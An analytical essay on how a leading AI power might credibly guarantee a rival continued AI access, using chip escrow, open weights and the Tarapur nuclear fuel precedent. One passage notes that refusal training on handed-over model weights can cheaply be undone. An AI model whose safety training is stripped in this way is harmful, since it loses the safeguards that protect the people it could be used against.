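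Reducible costs are payments that a state makes in advance and can partly recover later, depending on what it does. The political scientist Kai Quek, whose classification Patell and Guest adopt, gives the example of bomb shelters, which cost money to build but save lives if the government goes to war. Building them shows that a government is ready to fight. To reassure a rival, a state would instead have to recover its payment by keeping the peace or by continuing to supply AI access. If it broke its promise, it would lose the payment whether or not voters were angry. But that loss would have to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise, and governments have little experience of such arrangements.

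A state makes a foreclosure guarantee by removing its own ability to do what its rival fears. Patell and Guest consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and AI systems that always refuse to help subjugate another country. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and the rival would also have to be convinced that the state had no secret system without these limits.

A guarantee of access is easier to check. Once the leading state has handed over a model's weights, the lagging state can run the model and see that it works. For that model p is close to 1, though the leading state can still withhold the next one. The leading state also gives up control over how the lagging state uses the technology. It could train the model to refuse weapons work before handing it over, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo such training.

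### Chips in escrow

Among reducible costs, Patell and Guest examine escrow most closely. In escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and releases it only if the owner keeps an agreement. They think chips are a promising deposit. The United States could house many of them in a country over which it had little control and keep using them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would lose little by keeping its promise, which makes the arrangement easier to accept than handing over money.

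For a promise of access, the host could instead give the chips to the lagging state. Losing the chips would penalize the leading state, which raises p, and receiving them would compensate the lagging state, which lowers the p it needs. In the far-behind example, suppose the forfeited chips would raise the lagging state's position after a cut-off from 70 to 78. It would then accept access at any p above 0.26, rather than 0.43. If the host destroyed the chips, the leading state would still be penalized, but the lagging state would not be compensated.

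Because of the power shift, a deposit of fixed size would become a smaller share of the leading state's computing power. Suppose the leading state deposits a fifth of its computing power and then doubles its total every year. Two years later the deposit is only 5 per cent of what it owns, and losing it would hardly matter. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow over time, but the leading state could also break a promise to keep adding chips.

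A fixed return date is also a problem, because a state can wait until it has its deposit back and then break its word. Patell and Guest still see some value in a fixed period, since the other side could use it to catch up. Leaving the chips in escrow indefinitely avoids the deadline, and is possible only because the owner can still use them while they are there.

The leading state might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy them at the first sign of trouble, so the leading state would have to strike two targets at once. The choice of host therefore matters, because a small country that bought its own chips from the United States might hesitate to hand American property to China, and Chinese leaders would take that into account.

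Automatic penalties would leave the host less room to hesitate. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. If a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A host could similarly have standing instructions to hand over the chips if deliveries to the lagging state fell below an agreed level for three months. But deliveries could also fall because of a factory fire, and checking the cause would give the leading state a way to delay the penalty.

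Placing the chips on the lagging state's soil would remove the need for a host, and the leading state could not get them back without an invasion. But the lagging state could seize them at any time. Suppose the leading state has 100 units of computing power, the lagging state has 20, and the leading state puts 20 of its units in the lagging state's territory. If the lagging state seizes them, a lead of five to one becomes a lead of two to one.

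The deposit would also give the lagging state more to gain from an attack. Suppose seizing the chips at the start of a war would raise the value of fighting in the far-behind example from 85 to 90. Since a cut-off would leave the lagging state with 78, it would now need a p above 0.44 to stay at peace, slightly more than with no escrow at all. The leading state could protect itself by fitting the chips with a remote off switch, but it could also use the switch to end the access, which would make the escrow worth very little.

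Publishing a model's weights openly requires no deposit and has the same effect on p as handing them over privately. No later government can recall the copies.

A jointly owned data centre would raise p if each partner had work there that it would lose by closing the site. But if the centre stood in the leading state, that state could still shut its partner out, and the lagging state's ownership share would then be a legal claim against a government that had already broken its promise.

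### American fuel for India's reactors

The United States once made India an unusually firm promise to supply the fuel for a sensitive technology. On 8 August 1963 it agreed to fuel a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, for which the American company General Electric would supply two reactors. The agreement took effect that October and was to last thirty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, later reprinted it in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971).

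The United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium that the Tarapur power station needed. India agreed to run the station only on this uranium and material produced from it, and could stock no more than one full load plus whatever the two governments thought necessary for continuous operation. The agreement therefore left India with a single supplier and a limited reserve. The United States could suspend it if India misused the supplies and did not correct the misuse within a reasonable time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) describes the fuel guarantee as an anomaly, since other American nuclear agreements reportedly set terms for trade without guaranteeing any.

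In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a different reactor, for which the United States had supplied heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection before they could buy American nuclear fuel. The 1963 agreement had required inspection only of what went to Tarapur or came from it, and India refused to accept more.

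President Jimmy Carter tried to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed the exports, would not approve them, but the president could overrule it unless both houses of Congress objected. Carter's *Executive Order 12055* (1978) authorised one shipment that April, and in June 1980 he authorised nearly 40 tonnes more. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the 1980 shipment, but the Senate allowed it by 48 votes to 46. American nuclear exports to India stopped after 1980, seventeen years into the thirty-year supply that the United States had promised.

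In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) gave Congress several reasons for sending nuclear fuel to India. One was that India might otherwise claim that the United States had broken their agreement and so released India from its duty not to reprocess the fuel it already had. Reprocessing separates out plutonium, which can be used in bombs, so the fuel India already had gave the president a reason to keep supplying more. A lagging state could offer a similar bargain over AI by accepting inspections, or limits on how it used shared models, that would lapse if its access were withdrawn.

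Carter was persuaded to keep the written promise to supply Tarapur, but most of the House was not. Copeland lists a legislature that will not follow the executive among six developments that change a supplier's willingness to trade, and at Tarapur Congress's opposition decided the matter. India's own nuclear test had given Congress its reason to object, so India could have made the supply more secure by not testing. But India could not have known in 1963 that the United States would later require inspections of all of India's nuclear programme.

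The quarrel ended without any threat of war. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, India agree to end row over A-fuel supply* reported at the time that President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had agreed in July 1982 to settle it. That October India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of parliament, that the Americans had proposed France as a substitute supplier. France sold the fuel until 1995, when it adopted the same inspection requirement, and China and then Russia supplied it after that. Tarapur was one power station, and India could find other sellers. A state that had rebuilt much of its economy around a rival's AI would have far more to lose and perhaps nobody else to buy from.

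When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States, announced in July 2007, it obtained assurances in case its fuel supply was cut off. The United States said it would support an Indian fuel reserve to last the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies failed, the two governments would bring together other supplier countries to restore them. Both measures would have left India better off after a cut-off, whatever the United States later decided.

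But President Bush told Congress in 2008 that these assurances were "political commitments" and not legally binding. Congress had already said that the reserve should match reasonable operating needs, and had made it American policy to try to prevent other countries from supplying India if the United States stopped its own exports. The State Department said that the assurances covered only interruptions that were not India's fault, and would not protect it from the consequences of another nuclear test.

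### The IAEA's fuel bank

The IAEA has since set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium that no single supplier controls. Its governing board approved the reserve in December 2010, and it opened in Kazakhstan in December 2019. It holds 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says could power a large city for three years. Donors, including the United States, gave $150 million to cover the reserve's estimated costs for twenty years, according to NucNet.

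A country can apply to the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel anywhere else, and it must pay to replace what it takes. The IAEA also requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all of a country's declared nuclear material to inspection, and a clean finding in its most recent inspection report. India, which keeps its weapons programme outside inspection, would not qualify, so the bank would not have helped in the dispute over Tarapur.

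The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that no country had asked for fuel since the bank opened. The lack of requests is weak evidence of whether the bank works, because its purpose is partly to make countries confident enough not to build their own enrichment plants. In the theory, the bank does not change p for the original supplier, but it makes losing that supplier less harmful.

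An AI equivalent of the fuel bank would be harder to run. Stored uranium can still fuel a reactor years later, but stored chips would become outdated unless someone kept replacing them, and the best source of new chips would be the leading state. An international body could instead run a data centre and reserve time on it for any country whose supplier had cut it off. This might reassure smaller countries that faced a commercial dispute or a sudden change in licensing rules. But a great power would need far more computing than such a centre could spare, and its dispute with its supplier would probably be about military use, which the fuel bank does not cover.

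### The case for keeping access conditional

Some writers think the leading state should not bind itself at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an agreement between the United States and China would restrain only the United States, because American courts and officials would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own side did not comply. As precedents they cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms control. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud computing and software as broadly as possible. They are writing about limits on AI, not promises to share it, but they would object even more strongly to an access agreement, since it would also give China the technology.

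Dodge and Hochberg's argument has the awkward consequence that if American institutions really hold the government to its agreements, American promises are worth more than most, and China's leaders should put p fairly high. Judging by the Tarapur case, those institutions seem to constrain the government less than Dodge and Hochberg suppose, since Congress simply changed the law. Their argument also leaves out the chance that denying access could make war more likely, since a state in the far-behind position would fight if refused. Their case is stronger between nuclear powers, where war is probably worth much less.

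CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, starts from the view that nuclear deterrence already keeps the United States secure. On that view, China's progress in AI does not threaten American survival, and Washington could use less punitive economic policies. A government that believed this would find it easier to promise lasting access, but Lonergan and Jensen do not propose a way to bind a later government that disagreed.

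Other writers would make access to AI conditional. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes proposals for an international consortium that would give its members immediate access to the most advanced models and penalise those that broke its rules. Karl Mueller expects rewards to work best when they depend on good behaviour.

The strongest reason to make access conditional is that access nobody can withdraw does not deter anything. Suppose a lagging state with lasting access could gain 5 by sabotaging the leading state's data centres. If it would keep its access whatever it did, it would benefit from sabotage. If the leading state would end the access on catching it, and the lagging state would lose 35 as a result, sabotage would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught rose above one in seven. A guarantee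 that access could never be withdrawn would therefore remove one of the reasons for offering it.

Being able to make binding promises could also expose the leading state to pressure. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States became able to make firm commitments about AI, adversaries might try to force it into commitments it should refuse. A rival that could credibly threaten war might demand more chips in escrow each year.

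Conditions need not lower p much if the lagging state can be sure of meeting them. A government with no intention of attacking would hardly worry about a rule that ended access only after an armed attack. But any government would worry if the leading state could end access for "security reasons", because the leading state could find such a reason whenever it wanted. India's case falls between the two, because India broke the terms as the Americans understood them and then faced new ones.

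It also matters who decides whether a condition has been met. The IAEA's fuel bank relies on the agency's inspectors, so a supplier's accusation is not enough to disqualify a country. Inspectors can count uranium and check seals, but Patell and Guest describe the technology for verifying claims about AI systems as still at an early stage. Without it, the leading state would have to judge its rival's conduct itself.
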